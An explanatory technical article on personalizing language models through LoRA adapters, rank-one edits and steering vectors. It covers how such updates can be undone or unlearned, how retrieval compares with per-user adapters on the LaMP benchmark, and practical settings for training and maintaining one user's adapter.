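# Personalizing language models with small weight updates, and undoing those updates

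## What a small update is and what it means to undo one

Personalizing a language model means adapting a shared model to one person or one body of data. A developer can put facts about the person into the prompt (the text that the model receives) or change the model itself. An update to the model often has less than one per cent as many numbers as the model, and in one recent design only eight numbers are specific to each user. If a user closes an account or a stored fact proves false, someone has to return the model to its earlier state. How well that works depends on the kind of change and on what one accepts as the earlier state.

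### Weights, fine-tuning and its cost

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does so through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation (also called a hidden state), a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Most of the computing inside a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. If x is an incoming vector of n numbers, and the matrix W has m rows and n columns, the outgoing vector of m numbers is

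h = Wx.

Each entry of W is a weight, which sets how much one incoming number contributes to one outgoing number. Unlike activations, the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. The weights and some smaller terms make up the model's parameters. The base model is the shared model with the parameters it had before any user's update.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each weight to make the desired text more probable. It then moves the weights a small step that way. After many such steps, W has become W + ΔW. In full fine-tuning, ΔW has as many free numbers as W itself, so it takes a lot of storage and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. One fine-tuned copy takes up 350 GB, so a hundred copies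 take up about 35 TB. Training needs 1.2 TB of graphics-card memory, partly because the optimizer (the routine that sets the size of each step) keeps its own running figures for every weight it trains.

A small update is a change with far fewer free numbers than the model has parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to get one. It rests on a hypothesis about ΔW, namely that the change which fine-tuning needs has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can act. LoRA therefore writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

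W' = W + sBA

Here W is m × n as before, B is m × r, A is r × n, r is the chosen rank, and s is a scaling factor, which Hu and colleagues set to a constant divided by r. Training changes only A and B and leaves W fixed. B starts at zero, so W' initially equals W and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Each row of A measures how far the input points in one direction, and the update moves the output along the matching column of B in proportion to that amount. An update with r = 1 can therefore move the output along only one line, while an update with r = 8 has eight lines to combine.

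A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with several billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries. Together they have 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. The product BA is a full-sized matrix, but those 65,536 numbers determine it, so they are all that anyone has to train or store.

Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 updates to only two kinds of matrix. A hundred adapted models then take 354 GB, nearly all of it for the shared base model. Training memory fell to 350 GB. In their experiments, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288, though they expected harder tasks to need more trainable numbers.

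### Three forms of update

An adapter is a trained update that the operator stores apart from the base model and can attach or detach. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained one adapter per user on that user's past texts, ratings or exchanges. Such an adapter typically has under 1 per cent of the base model's parameters. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, still counted 4.19 million parameters per user in the version of this method that they tested, compared with eight in their own design, where users share all other parameters. An operator can also merge an adapter by adding sBA to W and storing only the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, and subtracting sBA recovers W, apart from any rounding error.

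A direct edit is a computed change to chosen weights that alters one fact or behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat one matrix in the middle layers as a memory of pairs. A key vector k stands for a subject, and the matrix turns it into a value vector v, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, ROME sets

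W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The formula uses C, a table of how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text, to limit the disturbance to other stored pairs. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*. The edit is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA update with r = 1. Unlike LoRA, ROME first searches for a v* that makes the new answer likely, then uses the formula to compute the whole change in one step.

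A steering vector leaves the weights alone and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a version built from a single pair of prompts, the word "weddings" and a blank. The difference between their activations, added while the model continues some other text, turns the continuation towards weddings. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses a whole set of contrasting pairs instead. In the general form that *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives,

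δ = (mean activation over positive prompts) − (mean activation over negative prompts), and h' = h + αδ,

where α is the strength. Positive and negative prompts often differ in length or format as well as in the intended concept, and δ may pick up those differences too. The eight numbers per user in the design of Sui and colleagues act at this same place: shared matrices expand them into a vector, which the model adds to its activations. Setting α to zero ends the effect at once.

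### Four meanings of undoing

Meng and colleagues also compiled CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements for testing edits. One record, about the actress Danielle Darrieux, uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The correct completion is "French", and the edit makes the model answer "English". Suppose someone now wants to undo the edit.

Exact restoration returns the weights to their former values. An operator who saved W before the edit can load it back, and the model then computes what it did before for every prompt. This guarantee covers only the weights. If the service also stored a note that Darrieux's language is English, and still inserts that note into the prompt, users may keep getting "English" even after the weights are restored.

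Behavioural recovery requires only that the model answer as it did before, whatever its weights now are. An operator without a saved copy might attempt a reverse edit by running ROME again with "French" as the target. This need not restore W. By the formula above, even with the same key, the second change cancels the first only if its value vector equals the old product Wk*. ROME searches for any value vector that makes "French" likely, and many do. The model can therefore answer "French" again while its matrix still differs from W by a rank-one matrix.

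Undoing an edit sometimes removes the new behaviour without restoring the old one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to neutralise edits without access to the original weights. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, originally completed the prompt "National Highway 45 is located in the country of" with Georgia. The edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and after the attempted reversal the model gave Mexico. Because of such cases, Youssef and colleagues use two scores: editing accuracy, the share of answers that still match the edit, and reversal accuracy, the share that match the original. On Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, their best setting gave a reversal accuracy of 80 per cent and an editing accuracy of 6 per cent, so about one answer in seven matched neither. This may be good enough for someone who only wants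 a planted falsehood gone, but it does not fully restore the old model.

A request to remove the influence of a person's data concerns how the model was trained, so the model's current answers cannot settle whether the request has been met. Suppose a developer trained the base model on a large collection that included a user's letters, and later trained an adapter for that user on the same letters. Detaching the adapter restores the base weights exactly, but the letters also helped shape those weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a single training example inside a model's parameters the way one deletes a row from a database. A developer can instead train a new model on data without the letters, which researchers often call the gold standard.

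Even then the new model may write something that resembles the letters, because models generalise beyond their data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A model could still produce images that look like him even if its developer had removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data. Conversely, a filter on the outputs can suppress a text without removing the data's influence on the model. The word "unlearning" now covers both removing the data's influence and suppressing outputs, so a claim that a model has unlearned something is unclear unless the speaker specifies which. What the law on erasing personal data requires is a separate question.

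### Behavioural reversibility

Exact restoration is easy to check, since one can compare the weights number by number. Behavioural recovery needs a definition, because "as before" could refer to one prompt or to all of them. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, offer an operational one. Let M₀ be the original model, M₁ the edited model, and M₂ the model after an operation that aims to undo the edit. The model counts as reversible if

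d(M₂) ≈ d(M₀) for every d in D,

where D is a set of test dimensions. They use four: correctness on the edited fact, answers to rephrased prompts, answers about neighbouring facts, and the general stability of the model. They treat reversibility as a matter of degree, and any remaining loss on any dimension counts as incomplete reversal.

The definition is only as strict as the choice of D, since a model may match the original on every test in the set and differ from it elsewhere. A reversal can also restore a model on one dimension while moving it further from the original on another. When Caddeo and colleagues reversed edits made by fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the original fact again became more probable than the edited one in every case. But the median perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 2 per cent above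 the original after the edit to 8 per cent above it after the reversal.

The target is the original model's score, which is often well short of perfect. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer on only 78.1 per cent of prompts about neighbouring facts before editing. A reverted model has recovered on this measure if it scores 78, so a score of 99 would mean that it had changed, even if the change looked like an improvement.

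### The measures

Caddeo and colleagues take their measures of correctness from Meng and colleagues. Each measure compares the probability of the original answer o with that of the new answer o'.

Success on the target prompt, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model gives o' a higher probability than o on the prompt that defined the edit. Success on paraphrases is the same measure on other wordings, such as "Danielle Darrieux, a native". Success on neighbouring facts, which the edit should not change, means that the correct answer is still more likely than the edited one. For example, French should still be more likely than English after "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is". After a reversal, success on the target prompt and its paraphrases means that the model again gives o a higher probability than o'.

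These scores compare only two answers and ignore all others. A model that ranks Georgia above Venezuela passes the test on the target prompt even if it ranks Mexico above both. The two scores of Youssef and colleagues are stricter because they depend on the token that the model ranks first.

Perplexity applies to a running text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

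A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. A rise in perplexity on text unrelated to the edit is a sign of general damage. Caddeo and colleagues measure perplexity on 1,000 English sentences, report its ratio to the original model's value, and call it collapse when perplexity passes 1,000. Because perplexity is an average over a fixed text, it can miss a change that appears only on certain prompts.

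KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens. With p for the original model and q for the altered one,

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as q takes probability away from tokens that p favours. Suppose that the original model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 and "English" 0.1, and that the reverted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. French leads in both, so the test on the target prompt records a full success. The KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. For GPT-J, Youssef and colleagues found an average of 11.57 with the edit in place and 0.22 at their best setting for reversal. The calculation needs the original model's probabilities on the same prompts, so anyone who plans to check an undo in this way has to keep the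 base model, or record its outputs before making the update.

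## Deciding whether a user's data belongs in the prompt or in the weights

An operator can store a user's past texts, ratings or exchanges and include some of them in each prompt, or train an adapter on them. Text in the prompt is easy to add and delete. An adapter takes up no room in the prompt and can reflect the user's whole history, but someone has to train and store it. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which method gives better answers, largely because the teams set up their comparisons differently.

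Operators commonly put a user's data in the prompt in one of two ways. With retrieval, a search program compares the current request with the user's records and copies the closest few into the prompt. With a written profile, a language model summarises the records once, and the operator adds that summary to every prompt.

### The LaMP benchmark

Most comparisons use the LaMP (Language Model Personalization) benchmark. In *LaMP* (2023), Salemi, Mysore and colleagues built seven tasks from real people's records. Each test question consists of an input, the user's actual output, and the user's other records. In three tasks, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a user will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a research paper title, an email subject line, or a tweet in the user's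 style. Film tagging replaced an earlier task, sorting news articles into categories, but some researchers still use both.

The benchmark has two splits. One tests the model on users who are not in the training data. The other divides each user's records by date, with the newest used as test questions and the older ones as the history. Studies of private adapters use the split by date.

For tags, categories and citations, the score is accuracy, the share of correct choices. For ratings, it is the average error in stars, so lower is better. For written text, it is usually ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's version shares with the one the user wrote. A good headline in different words gets a low ROUGE-1 score, so a user might well prefer a version that scores worse.

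The first experiments with LaMP showed that the choice of records in the prompt affects accuracy. On film tagging for new users, the small model Flan-T5-base reached an accuracy of 0.468 without any history. One random record from the same user raised this to 0.497, and the record closest in meaning to the request raised it to 0.536. A random record drawn from all users lowered it to 0.442, so the gain did not come just from seeing an example of the task.

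Researchers still use the benchmark with newer models. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tests ways of choosing which history to put in the prompt on Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights stay fixed. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, because the organisers don't release the official test answers and papers evaluate on different data instead. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on the validation questions, while Tan and colleagues made their own test set from the 100 users with the longest histories.

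### Retrieval against a private adapter

Sui and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They started with a task adapter trained on other people's records, which teaches the model the task but nothing about the test user. This adapter raised the share of films the model tagged correctly from 3.2 per cent to 47 per cent. They then added either one retrieved record or a private adapter trained on the test user's history.

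| Task and measure | Task adapter only | With one retrieved record | With a private adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 |

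The private adapter does better on every task except news categories, though on tweets the gap is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Its lead on ratings comes from only 112 reviews and totals about four stars across them. Chance is less likely to explain why it leads on film tagging and trails on news categories, because those tasks have 3,302 and 6,033 test questions, though the questions come from only 100 and 49 users.

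Retrieval was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it supplied only one record. Tan and colleagues had earlier tested it with one, two and four records on the same base model. On film tagging, its accuracy was 0.587 with one record, 0.598 with two and 0.622 with four, compared with 0.600 for a private adapter without retrieval. Which method is more accurate on this task therefore depends on how many records the operator puts in the prompt. With four records, retrieval did better than the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks: citations, film tags, news categories, headlines and tweets. The adapter did better on ratings and scholarly titles.

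An adapter combined with four retrieved records scored 0.645 on film tagging and 0.838 on news categories, better than either method alone. But on ratings, adding the records raised the adapter's average error from 0.179 to 0.223 stars, the same as the model's error without personalization. Tan and colleagues suspect that irrelevant records sometimes make the model's predictions worse.

Written profiles were even less consistent. A profile raised accuracy on citations from 0.659 to 0.756, compared with 0.691 for four retrieved records, but on ratings it increased the average error from 0.223 to 0.321 stars. A summary of someone's research interests obviously helps a model choose between two papers, but it is less clear what a summary adds when the model has to turn a review's text into a star rating.

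Salemi and Zamani (2025) found a much wider gap in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Averaged over the seven LaMP tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92 per cent, a LoRA adapter for each user by 1.07 per cent, and the two together by 15.98 per cent. On film tagging, the adapter raised accuracy from 0.359 to 0.360, while the best retrieval method reached 0.430.

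The starting point is probably part of the explanation. Salemi and Zamani wanted no user's data to influence another user's model, so they used Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, without a task adapter. Each private adapter therefore had to learn both the task and the person from one person's records. In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, the model had already been trained on 3,181 film-tagging examples from other users, so the private adapter only had to add what was particular to one user. The base models and training settings also differed, so the results do not isolate the task adapter's contribution.

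The users' histories also differed in length. Tan and colleagues' users had an average of 960 past reviews for the ratings task and 121 past tweets for the tweet task, against 185 and 16 for Salemi and Zamani's. The shorter histories may well have made Salemi and Zamani's adapters less effective, but they can't explain the film tagging results, where Salemi and Zamani's users had longer histories on average (87 records against 56). In Salemi and Zamani's data, users with more records were more likely to gain from an adapter and less likely to gain from retrieval. They suggest that the right record is harder to find in a larger store. They counted only whether each user's score rose or fell, so we can't tell from their analysis how much a longer history helps.

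Private adapters may not need long histories. Sui and colleagues trained private adapters for headline writing on only each journalist's earliest record and got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.215, compared with 0.216 for the full history, which averages 270 records. The single record produced nearly all of the gain over the task adapter, which scored 0.186. One headline can reveal very little about a journalist's style, so a private adapter can score well without having learned much about its user. Perhaps much of the gain came from further training on headlines in general.

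Retrieval also varied in strength. Salemi and Zamani always supplied four records, and their best version used a selector that picked a search method for each request. On film tagging, plain word matching scored 0.387, so more than half of retrieval's gain came from better selection. Together, these experiments favour retrieval over an adapter alone when the search is good and the prompt holds several useful records. Adding an adapter to good retrieval usually helps a little.

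Retrieval does worse when nothing in the history resembles the request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only each user's 100 least relevant records. On citations, retrieving one record then gave an accuracy of 0.626, below the 0.659 of the model without personalization, while the private adapter stayed at 0.683. On tweets, retrieval still beat the adapter, 0.543 to 0.528, possibly because a person's tweets share a style even when their subjects are unrelated.

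### Training on the pages a person has read

Most LaMP histories consist of past answers to the same kind of question as the test. A person's wider reading is much less closely related to any one task. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) asked participants to export their Google search histories, then collected the text of the pages they had visited. For each of 150 people, they trained a DoRA adapter on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, to predict the next token in this text, without any questions or instructions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

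Wigbels and colleagues tested whether the adapters had learned anything personal by evaluating them on held-out pages. A person's own adapter lowered the average negative log probability per token on that person's pages by 0.380, which reduced perplexity by about a third. The same adapters also lowered it by about 0.27 on other participants' pages, so over two thirds of the gain came from better prediction of such pages in general. The remaining 0.107 was specific to the person and consistent across participants.

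The researchers next tested whether the model would answer like the person. All participants had taken a 36-question multiple-choice quiz on general knowledge, and the analysis used the answers of 138 of them. Under the main scoring method, the model's preferred option matched the participant's answer 33.7 per cent of the time without the adapter and 32.9 per cent with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. A simpler scoring method showed a gain, from 27.1 to 32.1 per cent, but the researchers attribute it to the model's preference for certain generic wordings.

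The adapters added knowledge to the model but made it a worse imitation of the person. On questions that a participant had answered correctly, the right option became more probable relative to the wrong ones. But when the participant had answered wrongly, the probability of the participant's own answer fell from 0.274 to 0.230. One possible reason is that people forget much of what they read, so their browsing history contains facts they no longer know. Retrieval did not fix this, since putting the five most relevant passages from the person's pages into the prompt added almost nothing.

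The training also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. On a small set of control questions, the adapted models chose the correct option 70 to 72 per cent of the time when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full wording, up from 50 per cent for the base model. When the researchers scored the letter each model gave (A, B, C or D), the adapted models did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The adapted models had the knowledge but could no longer express it in the requested format. Wigbels and colleagues attribute this to training on plain running text without any general data mixed in, which other researchers had already found to weaken instruction-following. Training a chat assistant on raw personal documents in this way could make it less usable even if it adds knowledge.

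### What deletion removes

Removing a text is simplest when the model sees it only through the prompt. Once the operator deletes the record and its entry in the search index, later prompts cannot include the text, and the weights never changed. The operator also has to rewrite any written profile of the user from the remaining records, because a summary can preserve a fact after its source record is deleted.

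Deleting a whole adapter is easy, but removing a single text from one is much harder. If a user wants to withdraw one letter out of 500, the straightforward solution is to train a new adapter on the other 499. A service that also uses retrieval must delete the stored letter too, since its contents could reappear through either the old adapter or the stored copy.

Removing a user's data is harder when several users share the weights. In Tan and colleagues' design, the task adapter learns from everyone outside the test group, and the operator then merges it into the base model. Deleting a test user's private adapter removes that user's data, but this doesn't work for people whose records helped train the shared part. In the version Sui and colleagues tested, 829 people contributed to the shared training for film tagging and 19,899 to that for product ratings. To remove one of them with certainty,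 the operator would have to repeat the shared training without that person's data. The same applies to designs that build each user's update from shared parts, however small the private code is.

Private adapters work best on a model that has already learned the task from other people's records, and those records' influence remains in the model when a user's adapter is deleted. Salemi and Zamani avoided such sharing, so deleting a user's adapter would also remove that user's data, but the adapters hardly helped in their experiment. An operator could avoid this problem by training the task adapter on public or licensed data, or on records from people who have agreed to permanent use.

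### Choosing for a given user

Keeping a user's data as text is also cheaper for most users. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, which took up about 18 TB, and their experiments used more than 10,000 GPU hours. They estimate that a platform with 100 million users would need 20 PB (20,000 TB) for adapters of 200 MB each. Retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every request. Adapters avoid the search, but a busy service has to keep loading different ones into memory. All these experiments used open research models, so they give a rough idea of what private adapters would cost for a large commercial assistant but don't show whether any company already trains them for one.

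Stored text is the better choice for a new user with few records, for facts that change, and for anything the user may later want to delete item by item. It also suits requests that closely resemble something the user has done before. If the service cannot train a task adapter on other people's data, Salemi and Zamani's results give little reason to train private adapters.

A private adapter makes more sense when a user has a long history of the same kind of task and past records rarely resemble the current request closely. The base model also needs to do the task well already. Privacy can be another reason, because a user who runs the model and trains the adapter on their own machine doesn't have to send their history to a provider. Before adopting an adapter, an operator should compare it with retrieval of at least four well-chosen records and with an adapter trained on another user's history.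 If the other user's adapter does equally well, the gain has little to do with the user's own history.

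## Training and maintaining an adapter for one user

Tan and colleagues and Sui and colleagues both tested private adapters made with a procedure called One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Training such an adapter takes seconds or minutes. The harder parts are choosing settings that suit a user's small history and keeping the adapter useful when the user's preferences or the base model change.

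### One PEFT Per User

The operator first trains a task adapter on other users' records, merges it into the base model and freezes the result. If the finished service will use retrieval or a written profile, the training prompts include those.

Next comes the private adapter. Each record in user u's history is a pair: an input x, such as a film description, and the user's own output y, such as the tag they chose. Training minimises

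L(A_u, B_u) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁; W + sB_uA_u),

where W now stands for the frozen weights with the task adapter merged in, and only A_u and B_u change. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that the user actually wrote. With retrieval, the prompt for x also contains similar records, but only ones from before x, since the finished service won't have later records either. Some histories have no inputs. For tweets, the model simply learns to predict each next token of the user's past tweets.

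When a request arrives, the service attaches that user's adapter and can also add retrieved records or a profile to the prompt. Tan and colleagues trained 100 adapters one after another in 12 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the task, or about 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user.

Starting a private adapter from a task adapter makes a large difference to its accuracy. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained film-tagging adapters for 20 people on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The task adapter alone was 42.9 per cent accurate. Private adapters trained from scratch averaged 48.2 per cent, but did worse than the task adapter for eight of the 20 people. Private adapters that started from the task adapter averaged 57.6 per cent and did worse than it for only two people.

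Pairing inputs with outputs also matters. Tan and colleagues' film-tagging adapters reached an accuracy of 0.600 when trained on descriptions paired with tags, but 0.486 on descriptions alone and 0.499 on tags alone, both close to the 0.478 of the model without personalization. An operator who plans to train adapters should therefore store each user response together with what the user was responding to.

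These results come from the 100 most active users for each task, whose histories average 56 to 960 records depending on the task. In a smaller check with 20 users at each of several activity levels, adapters helped at every level, and an adapter combined with retrieval had a larger lead when users had longer histories.

The 100 users may not be 100 different people. LaMP contains entries that may belong to the same person, and Tan and colleagues treated each entry as a separate user. When Chen and colleagues merged film-tagging entries that shared more than half their history, only 50 people remained. The task adapter may therefore have been trained on data from some supposedly unseen test users, in which case shared and private training were not fully separate.

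### The size of one adapter

Tan and colleagues used rank 8 and adapted two matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices. Both belong to the attention step, in which each token draws information from earlier ones. The query matrix helps determine which tokens it draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. Each has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model has 32 layers. The storage for one user is therefore:

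- per matrix: 65,536 parameters, as in the earlier rank-8 example
- per adapter: 65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 parameters
- in 16-bit precision, at two bytes each: 8,388,608 bytes, or about 8.4 MB

This agrees with the 4.19 million parameters that Sui and colleagues counted, which is about 0.06 per cent of the model. Tan and colleagues give 0.01 per cent for LoRA and 0.06 per cent for (IA)³, a method that only rescales activations. But they also rank LoRA as having the most trainable parameters, so they probably swapped the two figures.

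At this size, adapters for the 100 million users in Salemi and Zamani's estimate would need about 840 TB instead of 20 PB. An adapter's size depends more on the rank and the number of adapted matrices than on the base model. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 on all the main matrices of Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a quarter the size of Llama-2-7B, and each adapter took up 35 MB.

### Rank, learning rate and layers

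A small update trained with LoRA can learn almost as much as full fine-tuning. The broadest recent comparison is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The researchers work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and they used four customers' datasets and nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning predicted held-out text at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement.

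LoRA can fall further behind full fine-tuning when the learning rate, which scales each training step, is poorly chosen. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on classifying prompts by safety. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6 per cent and LoRA 82.6 per cent. Cutting both rates to a quarter raised accuracy on validation data by 3.4 points for LoRA and 0.2 points for full fine-tuning, so a poorly chosen rate could explain the whole gap. The same problem can make variants of LoRA look better than they are. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), plain LoRA performed about as well as its variants once each had a well-tuned rate.

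The best rate for a company's dataset can be far too high for one person's history. O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well for LoRA at every model size, with 5,000 training examples. Chen and colleagues trained film-tagging adapters on Qwen3.5-4B with between 69 and 188 films per person. Two passes over the history gave these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
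| 0.00005 | 61.2 |
| 0.0001 | 57.7 |
| 0.0002 | 53.8 |
| 0.0005 | 41.0 |

The task adapter alone scored 46.7 per cent, so personal training at the highest rate made the model worse. Chen and colleagues also used a larger scaling factor s (2 rather than 0.5), which increases the effect of each step, but that explains only part of the difference. Their adapters had already learned the task and needed a smaller correction. Tan and colleagues used an even lower rate, 0.00001.

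Rank seems to matter less for one user. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found gains up to about rank 64, but going from rank 8 to rank 64 lowered perplexity by at most 1 per cent. They didn't test whether this improved the answers. Chen and colleagues chose training settings separately for each rank and got accuracies of 54.6, 55.2 and 56.0 per cent at ranks 8, 16 and 32 on film tags from 19 people. With so few people, those differences are too small to show reliably which rank works better.

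A higher rank also lets the adapter fit its training examples more closely. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the final training loss on Gemma-2-9B fell from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32. A lower training loss can come from learning the task better or from memorizing the examples, so an operator should choose the rank by testing adapters on records they were not trained on.

Changing the rank usually requires retuning the learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that the best learning rate falls as the rank rises in one common set-up. In a related experiment by Chen and colleagues, a learning rate that gave 56.6 per cent at rank 8 gave only 50.3 per cent at rank 32, while a better-chosen rate gave 55.9 per cent at rank 32.

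The remaining choice is which matrices to adapt. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Many practitioners now adapt both. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter on MLP matrices can store 1.5 times as much as an attention adapter with the same number of parameters. The extra capacity may help with a large dataset, but a single user's history rarely requires it, and it lets the adapter memorize more private text. Rank 8 on the query and value matrices is a sensible starting point for one user, and the operator can expand the adapter if doing so improves scores on held-out records.

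### Failures during training

The first sign of too little history is unstable results. When Chen and colleagues trained the same film-tagging configuration twice for the same person, accuracy differed by 2.4 to 3.0 points on average. With so much noise, an operator can't reliably find the best settings for one person from a few records. On Qwen3.5-4B, tuning the learning rate and training length for each person gave accuracy 2.2 points lower than using the same settings for everyone. An operator should therefore choose settings based on results across many users, and keep a private adapter only if it beats the task adapter on that user's held-out records.

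The amount of history needed depends on the task. For product ratings, the task adapter alone was 64.0 per cent accurate. Training on 128 of each person's reviews raised accuracy to 73.8 per cent, and training on all 450 raised it to 75.1 per cent, so 128 reviews were enough for most of the gain.

The adapter may also memorize phrases from the user's old records, then repeat them in answers where they don't belong or reveal private details to someone else who uses the model. Even a small adapter can have room for a user's whole history. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* gives a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for small adapters on Qwen2.5 models. At that rate, the 4.19 million parameters of an OPPU adapter could hold about 1 MB. The average reviewer's 960 reviews, at roughly 200 tokens each, come to about 0.8 MB of plain text, and much less when compressed. Whether the adapter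 memorizes that much depends on the training. Studies of attacks that try to recover training data have found that LoRA memorizes less than full fine-tuning.

A simple test for memorization is to give the model the opening words of an old record, with and without the adapter, and see whether only the adapted model completes it. Another sign of overfitting is a training loss that keeps falling while results on held-out records get worse. In Chen and colleagues' headline-writing experiments, one pass over a journalist's articles raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the journalist's own headline, above the task adapter's score by 2.0 points on one model and 2.5 on another. After four passes at the same learning rate, almost all of that gain had disappeared.

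Training can also make the model worse at following instructions. It may answer in the wrong format, or produce headline-like text when the user asks for something else. Wigbels and colleagues saw a severe case after training on raw web pages, but question-and-answer data can cause it too. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes over the data, instruction-following declined while answers on the customers' tasks did not improve. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not make further passes safe. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising LoRA's learning rate also damaged the general language ability of Qwen2.5-7B.

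Small updates can therefore cause forgetting too, and the learning rate and number of passes over the data affect how much. The optimizer may also matter. The Muon optimizer preserved more instruction-following than the usual AdamW on all four of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, with similar task quality. Scores on the user's task won't reveal this damage, so an operator should also test the model on a fixed set of unrelated instructions before and after training. Refusals of harmful requests can weaken in the same way and need a separate test.

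### Keeping up with changing preferences

Even a well-trained adapter goes out of date when its user's tastes change. In OPPU, the operator can train a new adapter on the longer history, but this takes more computation each time and gives old and new preferences equal weight. Tan and colleagues left handling contradictory records to future work.

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, replace training for each user with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. WASP stands for Weight Adaptation for Streaming Personalization. For each user it stores a state, a set of vectors with one for every row of A and every column of B in the adapter. An update has three steps:

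1. The base model reads the new exchanges, and WASP averages each token's activations across the layers.
2. The hypernetwork revises the user's state by combining information across layers and drawing on those activations.
3. A final set of matrices converts the state into a new A and B.

The operator trains the hypernetwork once, on many users. After that, an update needs no gradients and no old exchanges, because the state carries over what earlier ones contributed. Before each update, WASP mixes the previous state Zₜ₋₁ with a learned starting state Z⁽⁰⁾:

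Zₜ = (1 − Λ)Z⁽⁰⁾ + ΛZₜ₋₁

The gate Λ is also learned and sets how much of the old state to keep, from almost none when Λ is near zero to nearly all when it is near one.

WASP also tests whether an update is worthwhile. For each batch of exchanges, it computes a surprise value uₜ based on how much worse the personalized model predicts the user's responses than the base model does. It keeps a running total, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ), and updates the adapter when Sₜ reaches a threshold. An operator using ordinary adapters could monitor the same comparison, since an adapter that predicts recent exchanges worse than the base model is probably out of date.

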